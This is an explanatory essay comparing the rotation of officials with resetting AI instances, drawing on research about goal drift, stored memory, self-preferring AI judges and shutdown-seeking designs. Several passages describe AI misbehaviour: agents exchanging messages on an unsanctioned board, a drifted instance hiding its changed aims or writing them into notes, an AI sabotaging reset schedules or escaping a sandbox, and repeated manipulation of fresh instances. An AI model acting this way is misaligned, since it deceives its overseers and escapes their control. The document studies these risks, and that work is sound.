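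Moving an official does not always cut his ties either. In *Moving Umbrella* (2021), Xiangyu Shi, Tianyang Xi and colleagues studied Chinese city leaders and business registrations, and found that when a leader moved to another city, firms from his old city invested more in his new one. The firms seem to have followed their protector, as an Ottoman governor's household followed its master. But a leader may also bring good firms with him because he knows their work, and their investment may benefit his new city.

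### Auditors from the same town

An official's home ties may also affect how strictly he supervises others. In *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (2021), Chu, Fisman and colleagues studied the chief auditors of Chinese provinces, who check the accounts of the cities below them. They compared audits of the same city under chief auditors who came from that city and chief auditors who came from elsewhere. Hometown auditors found 38% less questionable money.

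Two results make it more likely that hometown auditors were lenient, though fewer findings might also mean that city officials behaved better because they feared an auditor who knew the place. The gap in findings shrank when the province's personnel department ordered the audit because a top city official was leaving, so hometown auditors probably could find more when someone senior was watching. State-owned firms also manipulated their reported earnings more when a hometown auditor was in charge. However, nobody assigned auditors at random, and a new auditor may arrive at the same time as other changes in the provincial government.

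Chu and colleagues found that the gap stayed about the same throughout an auditor's time in office, so short terms would have done little to reduce it. The auditor's loyalties were formed before he took the post. An avoidance rule would have worked better, but a rule that only bars officials from running their home county or city does not stop them from auditing it from the provincial capital.

A similar problem arises inside private accounting firms. In *Auditors' hometown ties and audit quality*, Deng, Zhang and Liu studied the auditors who signed Chinese companies' accounts between 2007 and 2019. Audits were worse when the person who led the work and the colleague who reviewed it came from the same place. The link was weaker at the ten largest firms and where outside supervision was stronger. This is only a correlation, and firms that let people from the same town work together may be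 careless in other ways.

### What a successor can find out

Rotation can also improve the information that reaches the centre, because a newcomer has less reason to hide his predecessor's mistakes. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied this using records from a bank in Argentina in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010). The bank's loan officers rated the businesses they lent to, and each borrower normally got a new officer after about three years.

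As a change of loan officer approached, the outgoing officer's ratings of borrowers became more accurate and contained more bad news. An officer's record suffered if he admitted that a borrower was in trouble, but it suffered more if his successor exposed the problem. The bank's lending also followed the ratings more closely when a change was due. Much of the benefit came before anyone had moved, because officers knew roughly when they would be replaced. Indian officers, who may be transferred whenever the government changes, have less opportunity to put their files in order.

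The evidence comes from one bank, and a bank eventually learns whether a loan has gone bad, whereas a governor's superiors may never learn how many farmers he drove off the land. For rotation to expose problems, the successor must also gain something by reporting them, as a new Qing magistrate did when he reported money missing from his predecessor's accounts.

### Officials who could not break away

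None of these studies observed an official who could have broken away from the state. The officials in Abbink's experiment were students playing for small sums. An Indian officer who runs a district commands no army, and a chief minister who dislikes him can have him moved. Argentine loan officers could at worst lose their employer's money.

China's provincial party secretaries came closest, since some of them governed more people than most national governments do. But the centre chose them, decided their promotions and controlled the army. In 1994 Jiang Zemin reminded a meeting of secretaries that they might have money but "the center still has the power to select and fire personnel". No secretary in Persson and Zhuravskaya's sample led a revolt, so the study could not compare locals and outsiders on rebellion. It compared their school budgets and construction instead.

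Late Qing governors-general still moved when ordered, so counting transfers would not show the kind of control the court had lost. To test whether rotation prevents revolt, a researcher would need to compare officials with their own soldiers and revenue, some of whom were moved often and others left in place, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. The Tang, Roman and Ottoman frontiers had officials with soldiers and revenue, but rulers usually left a man in place because they trusted him, needed him or could not remove him.

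## What does resetting an AI instance do, and why has it been proposed?

A developer who keeps a saved copy of an AI model can restart from it at any time, which no ruler could do with a governor who had changed in office. Developers already start fresh copies constantly for ordinary engineering reasons. Since 2010, a few writers have also proposed resets to keep artificial minds loyal.

### What a reset clears and what it leaves

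A language model such as Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Ordinary use does not change them. An AI instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task history. Instances of the same model start out alike and come to behave differently mainly because they process different text.

That text is the instance's working context. According to Anthropic, the context in Claude Code, a programming assistant, holds the user's instructions, the files the assistant has read, its own replies and some material the user never sees on screen. When the context fills up, the software may replace older text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Stored memory is text that the software keeps outside the model, often in ordinary files, and loads into the context of later instances.

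A reset ends an AI instance, or clears what the instance has accumulated, and starts again from a saved earlier state. How much a reset undoes depends on which parts of the instance's state it reaches.

| Step | Working context | Stored memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Summary replaces older text | Kept | Kept |
| New session | Cleared | Kept and loaded again | Kept |
| Full reset | Cleared | Cleared, or returned to an earlier version | Kept |
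| Return to an earlier model | Cleared | Developer's choice | Earlier set |

Even a full reset does not change the model's weights, so if training gave the model a bad aim, every new instance has that aim from the start. Resets can only address value drift, a change in an agent's aims caused by its experience after deployment. They also do not undo what the instance did in the outside world. A reset does not recall emails the instance sent, and a comment it wrote in a shared program will enter the context of the next instance that opens the file.

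### How current systems start a session

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, and two kinds of notes carry knowledge across sessions. Users write instruction files, and the assistant writes its own notes based on users' corrections and preferences. The software loads both at the start of every conversation. Anthropic adds that these notes influence the model but don't guarantee what it does, so a user who wants to rule out an action has to block it with separate software.

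Developers adopted fresh starts for a practical reason, not to keep AI systems from gaining power. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a context of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) eventually fills up, and that a model's performance declines well before that. A day-long task therefore has to pass through several contexts.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares work split across fresh sessions to a software project whose staff work in shifts, with each new engineer remembering nothing of the last shift. Fresh sessions sometimes declared the whole project finished when much of it was missing, or marked features as done without testing them properly. Anthropic's engineers had each session leave a progress log and a history of small, labelled changes to the code. They also kept a list of a couple of hundred features, each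 marked as passing or failing. A new session read the log, checked that the program still ran, built one feature, tested it as a user would, and only then marked it as passing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers at Anthropic added resets to clear the context more often. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of how assumptions can become outdated as models improve. If a later model can work through a long task without stopping early, these engineering reasons no longer justify resetting it.

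### Shulman's copies and Hanson's reply

The idea of resetting minds to keep them loyal came from a discussion of emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) wrote that an employer could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, copy it whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman expected groups of emulations that accepted such deletion for the sake of shared aims, which he called superorganisms, to outcompete groups that did not.

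The method could also produce workers whose motives the owner could trust. All copies of one saved state would begin with the same loyalties, so the owner could learn about all of them by putting some through psychological tests and staged situations. The copies might still change as their experiences differed. Shulman suggested that members of a superorganism could prevent this by agreeing in advance to be deleted after a limited time. He imagined billions of copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, each replaced after a short period of work by a fresh copy of the same saved state. He thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent.

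He also saw a use for resets in arms control. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of emulations to inspect everything in both territories. Regularly returning the teams to a saved state would erase what they had learned, so neither country would need to fear that the other would later use it to attack. The inspectors' loyalty hardly matters in this case.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought Shulman was picturing a mind's values as a small file that anyone could copy from one system to another. Hanson argued that values in a large mind may be hard to separate from everything else, so parts that adapt to different circumstances may also develop different values. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources.

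Hanson also expected resets to slow innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge these into one mind. An owner who keeps a single version must then use the copy that does best on average, which may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson doubted that shared values were worth this loss, because property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate. But he agreed that many copies of one trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

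### Resets in *AGI and Lock-in*

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman returned to the idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and ask whether an institution built from such systems could pursue one set of goals for millions of years. Error correction can preserve a digital file of the goals almost perfectly, but the systems that act on the goals must keep learning facts and adjusting their rules of thumb. If their values are spread across those rules, as human values seem to be, learning may shift those values.

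They generally recommend reducing the power of systems that have been acting and learning for a long time, and leaving as much control as possible with systems that have changed little. When a job needs little background, the institution can often return the system to a well-tested state. Short runs also make testing easier, since testers only have to cover short histories.

However, they write that constantly resetting every system "isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". A system that designs an engine has to remember last month's failed designs. For such work they propose three safeguards, each using fresher systems to check more experienced ones.

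A research system may work on a subject for a long time while copies of it that have spent much less time on the subject approve each new insight or design. These supervisors know less, so they cannot judge every decision correctly, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect them only to catch actions that would be catastrophic. The plan assumes that supervisors who have read only a little about a catastrophic step will recognize that it is dangerous, which may be false in a highly technical field.

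The institution would also keep testing its experienced systems in simulations of situations they might meet, especially high-stakes ones. Testers as capable as the system under test should be able to design simulations that it cannot recognise. They cannot simulate everything, though, because a very long history takes a lot of resources to reproduce, and a disloyal system could behave well until it had lived through one. For such cases, the proposal relies on supervision and on tools that read a system's internal computations. If testers seem to have been affected by what they were examining, the institution could reset both them and the system they tested.

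For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system to act as judges. Each copy would get a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others before they all discussed the case. If the verdict changed with the order of the arguments, the institution would know that the verdict depended on something other than its goals.

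A majority vote among copies reduces random errors. If each copy has a 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, independently of the others, a majority of five copies will be wrong in about 0.9% of cases, and a majority of nine in about 0.09%. But copies with the same weights are unlikely to err independently, because an argument that misleads one may well mislead them all. A vote would then make a wrong verdict look more reliable than it was.

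Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that such methods would also block changes that many people would want, such as those that come from reflection and learning more about the world. An institution that feared change enough could forbid its systems to study some philosophical questions. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines software that returns a whole community of digital people to an earlier state whenever somebody new is about to take power. He finds this disturbing, though he notes that the same software could protect human rights; in both cases, the reset serves the aims of whoever chose the saved state.

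### Do aims and conduct shift during long tasks?

Today's models are far from the systems in these proposals, but researchers have begun to measure whether their behaviour changes as text accumulates. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested changes in aims most directly, in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told models to maximise the profits of a fictional investment fund, then showed them news and messages urging them to favour companies with low emissions. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal, while the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

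Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they started from scratch, generally drifted further after taking over. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but across all the stock-trading tests only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. A model's own history could have the same effect. When the researchers replaced the original instructions with the opposite goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch.

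The clean and inherited runs used the same weights, so the drift came from the record in the context. Clearing that record should have restored the original conduct, provided nobody passed the record on. The experiment had only ten runs per setting and used models from 2024 and 2025. A second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Opinions seem to change more easily than assigned goals. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it processed texts from the opposing side. In tasks where choosing a tool implied a belief, the models' choices shifted in the same direction. Such a shift may be a reasonable response to an argument,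 and this possibility made it hard for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman to define drift.

The evidence so far from real working sessions is more about changes in a model's manner than in its aims. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly programming, that people had run with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They copied the context at several points in a session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that normally says it has no preferences might now answer "Python". They also put the question to the same model after an equal length of meaningless filler, and scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how fully it kept the usual assistant manner. In one long session tested on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler.

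The size of this effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap on one model was only 0.165 points, and when Ding and colleagues used models from five families as scorers, some of those models' scores showed a gap in the opposite direction. An extension in September 2026 found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6. A model's tone can also change without its goals changing.

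The study's findings about timing matter more for resets. The shift usually appeared early and then stayed about level, and the 169 compactions in the sessions did not remove it on average. A reminder of about 78 tokens mostly removed it, though the reminder seems to have worked as a general prompt to follow instructions. Nobody in the study restarted a session to see whether the usual manner returned. The copies given filler kept their usual manner, so an instance with a cleared context probably would too, at least at first. But real sessions on unrelated work produced a similar shift, so a fresh instance might change again as soon as it started working.

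*Drift No More?* (2025), a study of rewriting tasks and simulated customers, also found that drift levels off and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each exchange adds 0.1 to an instance's distance from its intended behaviour and removes a fifth of the distance already there. The distance then approaches 0.5, where the amount removed equals the amount added. A reset returns it to zero, but it is back at 0.34 after five exchanges and 0.45 after ten. If reminders doubled the share removed to two fifths, the distance would settle at 0.25. In this example, a reset every hundred exchanges would achieve less than regular reminders. Resets would have the advantage if drift grew slowly and without limit.

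### What notes bring back

An instance reset without notes loses the history of its task, but notes that restore the history may also restore the drift. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) show both effects in *Is this machine playing?*. They gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and encouraged it to explore without giving it a task. Every hour for thirty hours, they cleared its context and restored the island but kept its files, including one for past events and one for general knowledge.

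After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave four timed tasks to 13 of these agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, and to 13 new agents with the same weights but empty notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Eight experienced agents and two new ones built more than two towers of five blocks. The experienced agents were no better at building a single tall tower, which a new agent could perhaps learn to do within the hour.

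The researchers then edited the notes. One agent had recorded that throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent's notes had kept, through repeated resets, the false claim that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them. The agent built taller towers once the researchers removed the claim.

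The notes also carried habits from one session to the next. One agent checked its list of past drawings at the start of each session and laid out a new shape on the ground, for 25 sessions in a row. Nobody had assigned the agents a goal, so this did not depart from one, but it shows that clearing the context every hour does not stop an agent from developing its own habits. A person could at least read and correct these notes, which is much harder to do with weights.

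Stored notes about a user can affect unrelated work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored preferences such as thrift or impatience and gave models tasks where those preferences did not apply. All eight models chose worse settings for their software tools, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored notes were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to stress the models, so ordinary use probably causes fewer errors. Instructions to the model and filters that screen out irrelevant notes did not fully solve the problem.

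Rewriting the notes introduces further errors. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes how repeated summarising makes a record less accurate, for instance by changing the recorded strength of a user's preference. An agent may also write down a clumsy workaround and then use it indefinitely. To restore the agent's earlier behaviour, a developer would have to go back to an older version of the notes or check them line by line, and would lose some useful knowledge in the process.

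### Could a reset wrong the system?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. They think it may be possible to design systems that resets do not harm. They do not pursue the question further, partly because they also want to know what an unscrupulous institution could do.

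*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops the objection through Emma, an imaginary emulation whose mind matches that of a normal adult. Her makers erase her memory when she chooses badly. They also erase it regularly when she behaves well, to give her no chance to form subversive plans, and they return her to earlier states in which she works faster. Bradley and Saad count ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her. They allow that a person might survive losing some memories, but the makers also delete whole copies of Emma, and by ordinary moral standards it is seriously wrong to destroy a person.

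The company that made Emma could claim self-defence. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the deleted copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company created any danger the later ones posed. They also argue that giving Emma a pleasant life in return would not make up for the deletions, because a later kindness does not cancel a wrong, and a kindness to one copy does nothing for another that no longer exists. Their argument applies only to systems that have moral interests, so it gives no reason against clearing the context of a program that has none.

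Shulman had expected emulations to consent to being reset. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, hold that survival matters less than continuity of memory and character. On this view, deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought a person would survive having his body destroyed and an exact copy built elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought he would die. He concedes that the survey question was about a person's successor, while a deleted emulation leaves only a sibling copy.

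In discussing surveillance, Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's consent would justify little if her makers had first shaped her mind through deception and brainwashing. The same doubt applies to the consent of a worker whom an employer has selected and trained to accept deletion.

If continuity is what matters, the harm of a reset grows with the time since the last saved state. Losing an hour resembles a lapse of memory, while losing ten years would erase most of what distinguished the instance from other copies. A developer could reduce the loss by archiving the text it clears, because running the same weights on that text could later resume the instance roughly where it stopped. The archive would also preserve any drift, so the developer would have to keep the archived instance switched off or accept the risk of running it again.

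## Does an AI reset work like the rotation of officials?

Rotating officials and resetting AI instances both limit how long one agent can act on what it has picked up in its post, and neither requires proof of misconduct. But rotation gave a province a different governor, while a reset gives the developer the same model with its history cleared.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write in *AGI and Lock-in* that human institutions have done surprisingly well at holding to a goal with people who don't fully share it, so this should be easier for an institution whose AI systems start out loyal. That comparison is broad, and the more detailed parallels between rotating officials and resetting AI instances are mostly inferences from how the two practices work.

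| Point of comparison | Rotation of officials | Reset of an AI instance | Basis of the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | A different person | The same weights | Published argument |
| Enforcement | The official has to obey a recall | The developer restarts a program | Published argument |
| Ties from before the post | Avoidance rule | Ban on judging the model's own copies | Inference |
| What stays behind | Clerks and local notables | Notes, shared files, tools and human staff | Inference |
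| Time to learn the post | Often a year | Minutes, with good notes | Inference |
| End of the term | The official keeps what he took | The instance keeps nothing | Inference |
| Who gains control | The ruler | Whoever sets the schedule | Published argument |

### The same successor every time

Resets are easier to enforce than recalls. A recall depended on the governor's obedience, and Caesar invaded Italy rather than give up his command. *AGI and Lock-in* treats resetting digital minds as trivial, which is true while the developer controls the computers they run on. The advantage would disappear if an instance copied itself to machines outside the developer's control, just as the senate could hardly enforce a recall once a general's soldiers preferred him to the senate.

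A reset removes what an instance acquired in its post but leaves any fault it had at the start. Verres was probably dishonest before he reached Sicily, and the province was rid of him when Metellus took over. A reset would instead have put Verres back in office as he was on his first day, with any dishonesty he had brought with him.

Suppose one governor in five is dishonest and a province receives twenty governors in a row. It can expect about four dishonest ones, and has only about a 1% chance of getting none. Now suppose one model in five has a hidden bad aim from its training, and a developer runs twenty instances of one model. Because the instances share the same training, there is an 80% chance that none of them has the bad aim and a 20% chance that all twenty do. The average number of bad terms is four in both cases.

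Uniformity does help a developer look for the fault, because a test of one instance is informative about every other instance that starts from the same state. Rome, by contrast, learned nothing about Metellus from the trial of Verres. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a hypothetical in which testers hold many thousands of conversations, some relaxed and some highly stressful, with digital copies of one person to find out what that person really wants. No emperor could test a governor this way. If such tests revealed a bad aim in an AI, though, the developer would have to change the weights.

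Experience may also change an AI system in fewer ways than it changes a governor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several things that change people's values, including hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They think developers who understood how training forms a system's goals could reduce or remove these causes. New information could still change the system's values.

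### A flaw that every copy shares

A reset restores a model's way of reasoning along with its aims. In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the commenter Wei Dai described how this could go wrong. He imagined a civilisation permanently committed to maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new kind of matter that would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new matter serves some other end. None of the systems has stopped trying to maximise pleasure, so a search for changed values might find nothing.

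Dai considered whether the civilisation could protect itself by committing to a narrower goal, such as producing as much as possible of one kind of matter. He thought a bad argument could still mislead the systems about how to pursue it. He also doubted that anyone could design a filter to block every argument that exploits a flaw in their own reasoning.

Finnveden broadly agreed, and replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. As for the filter, it could confine most systems to narrow jobs and keep them from working on anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he called this a bad idea.

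Fresh copies of the original system are poor reviewers for this purpose because they share its flaw. Suppose that each copy misjudges 10% of cases, that half of these errors come from arguments that mislead every copy, and that the rest are independent. A majority of nine copies will be wrong in just over 5% of cases, and adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 5%. If all the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.09%.

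A succession of officials gave an empire some variety without anyone planning it, so a forged deed that fooled one magistrate might not fool the next. A developer resetting an AI would have to add that variety deliberately, by bringing in human reviewers or models from other companies. Even those models may share some of its flaws if they were trained on similar text.

### Keeping a model from judging its own copies

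An AI instance has no relatives or home town, so the nearest equivalent of an avoidance rule is a ban on a model judging its own copies. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes supervision that would break such a ban, because fresh copies would approve the work of experienced ones. Developers already use models to rank other models and select training data, and researchers have tested whether these judges favour their own answers.

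An AI judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this using questions with known correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference matched their better performance. Judges still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they had trouble answering. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this error.

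Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked how much of the remaining error was favouritism and how much was confusion. They rebuilt four earlier experiments. Where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model and compared the votes. On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average 39% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' poor answers. For Gemma 2 9B the difference was 22.9 points. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

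Some models judge their own answers more harshly than those of other models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models compared pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for other models' answers of similar quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Two of the paper's tables give conflicting figures for the same types of task, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the details.

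A ban that covered only exact copies would miss related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge rated its own output, yet judges gave extra support to models from their own family. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, puts this advantage at 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to call an answer from their own family unacceptable, but this did not substantially change the comparison between the models. Chinese governments had a similar problem with officials' ties beyond their birthplace, and extended their rules to relatives and neighbouring prefectures.

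Hiding who wrote an answer does not stop AI judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) disguised the style of the answers, but judges could still recognize their own when the answers expressed different opinions. The study concludes that self-preference can't be completely eliminated, because a judge would have to set aside its own beliefs about what is correct.

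A model that approves a copy's mistake may be making the same mistake itself, whereas a magistrate who forgave his cousins' taxes knew they owed the money. That would make the AI case closer to Dai's objection than to the favouritism that avoidance rules addressed.

Models from different companies may also share tastes. Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares a business interest as owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. If newer models also share tastes, using a judge from another company would remove only part of the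 bias. Similarly, a Qing magistrate from a distant province had much the same education as the gentlemen whose lawsuits he heard.

A reset does seem to make models less lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness or risk of actions, including code changes. The models rated the same action more favourably in the session that had produced it than in a fresh context. In one coding test, models rated a working change above a faulty one about 99% of the time in a fresh context, but 89% of the time when they gave the rating in the same reply as the code. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files if they were judging it as their own earlier work.

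Neither telling a model that it had written the work nor giving it more room to reason had much effect on its leniency. This depended largely on the session history, which a reset clears. A developer who has a fresh instance review the work therefore gets part of the benefit of an avoidance rule, even with the same weights.

### What stays when the instance goes

Qing magistrates came and went but relied on clerks who stayed and kept the registers. A new AI instance similarly depends on what its predecessors left, which may include notes, shared files and programs. A developer can delete a file more easily than a magistrate could replace a clerk, because clerks had incomes to protect and relatives waiting to take over. But a file that remains can pass on mistakes and habits, as the island experiment with hourly resets showed.

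Instances that run at the same time can also influence each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. If a developer reset every agent but left such a board in place, new agents could read it and continue where the others had stopped, so a reset has to cover every place where instances can leave text.

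The human staff resemble the clerks more closely, because they learn over time and have their own interests. The engineers who choose which notes and instructions to load know the model's habits well, while each new instance has only the information about them that they or earlier instances wrote down. Engineers could use this advantage to steer the system for their own purposes, and their managers would have trouble noticing if they saw only the instance's work.

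People outside the company have a similar advantage. A governor who refused a bribe could remember who had offered it, but a reset instance cannot, so the same person can try again. If a manipulation works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it on 100 fresh instances has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Whatever works may then work on other instances too, because they share the same weights. Abbink's experiment suggested that constantly changing partners discourages bribery, but there both sides were strangers each time. When only one side forgets, the developer has to keep track of attempts, for instance by keeping logs that instances cannot alter and blocking people who try repeatedly.

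Resets also leave the powers of the post unchanged. An instance that can transfer money or delete records can do so in its first minute, just as Vitellius commanded legions from the day he reached Lower Germany. The emperors responded by making commands smaller, and developers can similarly limit what each instance can do.

### Time to learn, and what the notes restore

The learning-time measure used earlier for officials, (T − L)/T, also applies to AI instances, with T as the length of a session and L as the time the instance needs to learn the task. An instance that spends ten minutes of a two-hour session reading notes has (120 − 10)/120, or 92%, of the session left for competent work, compared with 67% of the term for a governor who spent the first of his three years learning his province. Resets seem to lose a much smaller share of time than rotation, provided that the notes contain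 what the instance needs. An instance that had no notes and spent an hour working everything out again would have only 50% of the session left.

Fuller notes save time but carry over more drift. As an invented example, suppose each session adds one unit of drift and the notes pass on a share k of both the skill and the drift. The drift that a new instance inherits, S, then settles where S = k(S + 1), so S = k/(1 − k). Suppose also that learning from scratch takes 60 minutes and reading complete notes takes 10, so the learning time is 60 − 50k minutes.

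| Share that the notes pass on (k) | Learning time | Share of a two-hour session left for competent work | Drift at the start of a session, once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35 minutes | 71% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 15 minutes | 88% | 9 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 92% | Grows without limit |

Keeping nine tenths of the notes instead of half adds about 17 percentage points of competent work but multiplies the inherited drift by nine. With complete notes, resets do nothing to stop drift from accumulating. A developer could still keep it down by correcting the notes, but would then be relying on the correction rather than the reset.

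Skill and drift are hard to separate because both consist of conclusions from experience. A note that a customer always pays late is useful knowledge, but a note that the customer's complaints can wait might be useful or might mean that the instance now neglects something it was supposed to protect. *AGI and Lock-in* recognises the same difficulty even for a fresh copy that learns only the facts of a single case.

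Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted system that would give it a particular skill, then testing the result thoroughly. In the example, this would let the notes pass on more skill than drift. The handbooks for Qing magistrates worked in a similar way. A new magistrate could learn from them how to examine a corpse or check the accounts without inheriting his predecessor's friends.

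### Is there a reason to take what it can?

Olson's argument that a short stay rewards plunder assumes that the official can enjoy the proceeds afterwards. An AI instance cannot spend anything after it ends, so a short term does not give it this reason to plunder. The closest known effect in an AI was much milder than plunder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it neared its context limit.

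An instance could still have aims that outlast it. One whose aim is to raise a fund's profits might take a large gamble before its reset, or leave instructions for later instances. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that almost any definite objective gives a capable machine a reason to keep itself running, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A reset is less of a threat to the task than a permanent shutdown, because the next instance usually has the same weights and instructions and can continue the work, whereas a governor's successor was often his rival.

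This reassurance is weakest when an instance's aims have drifted, which is also when resets matter most. Being replaced matters little to an instance that still has its original aims, since its successor shares them. But an instance whose aims have drifted loses a great deal, because its successor will work toward different ones. If the drifted instance understood this, it would have a reason to hide the change or put its new aims into the notes.

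Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. It would do useful work only as a second choice when it could not reach the off switch, or in return for the developer's promise to switch it off. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The developer would make the inner one weak on purpose, so that an AI with any worrying ability could break out of it and reach the switch. For example, visiting a particular public website could trigger the switch. An AI that gained free access to the web would then visit the site at once and have no reason to use its access for anything else.

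As governor of Cilicia, Cicero was a little like an AI whose goal is to be shut down, because he was so anxious to go home that he had no reason to build a following there. But Conitzer warns that such an AI might do a good deal of damage first. It might delay while it changed the world to make its shutdown more certain, or create other AI systems to check that the shutdown had worked. If its training had taught it to complete every task, it might finish its second-choice work before switching itself off. It might even help similar AIs to shut down, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it.

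Conitzer also gives an informal proof that the design would prevent people from creating a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. Every dangerous AI must have more ability than it would need to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must increase abilities gradually enough to test an AI that can escape but is not yet dangerous. That AI must go straight to the switch, and people must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doubts that people would stop. Developers might instead restart the AI with a stronger inner sandbox, and keep doing so until the AI could cause serious harm.

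Routine resets fit awkwardly with this design, because the developer starts a new instance straight away. A reset would satisfy an AI whose goal was only to end its own instance, so it would have little reason to interfere. If its goal was for every copy to stop running, the next session would thwart that goal, and the AI might try to sabotage the schedule. Its response to resets would therefore depend heavily on how it understands its own ending, and Conitzer notes that developers may be unable to specify such goals precisely.

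### Who sets the schedule

Rotation strengthened the ruler against his officials. Resets similarly strengthen whoever chooses which saved state the AI returns to and when, and their effect could be more complete. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces launched a coup or let one succeed. A government that replaced these people with AI systems loyal to its goals would no longer face that danger. Rotation never removed the danger, because each new official was still a person who could refuse an order, as many Qing officers did in 1911.

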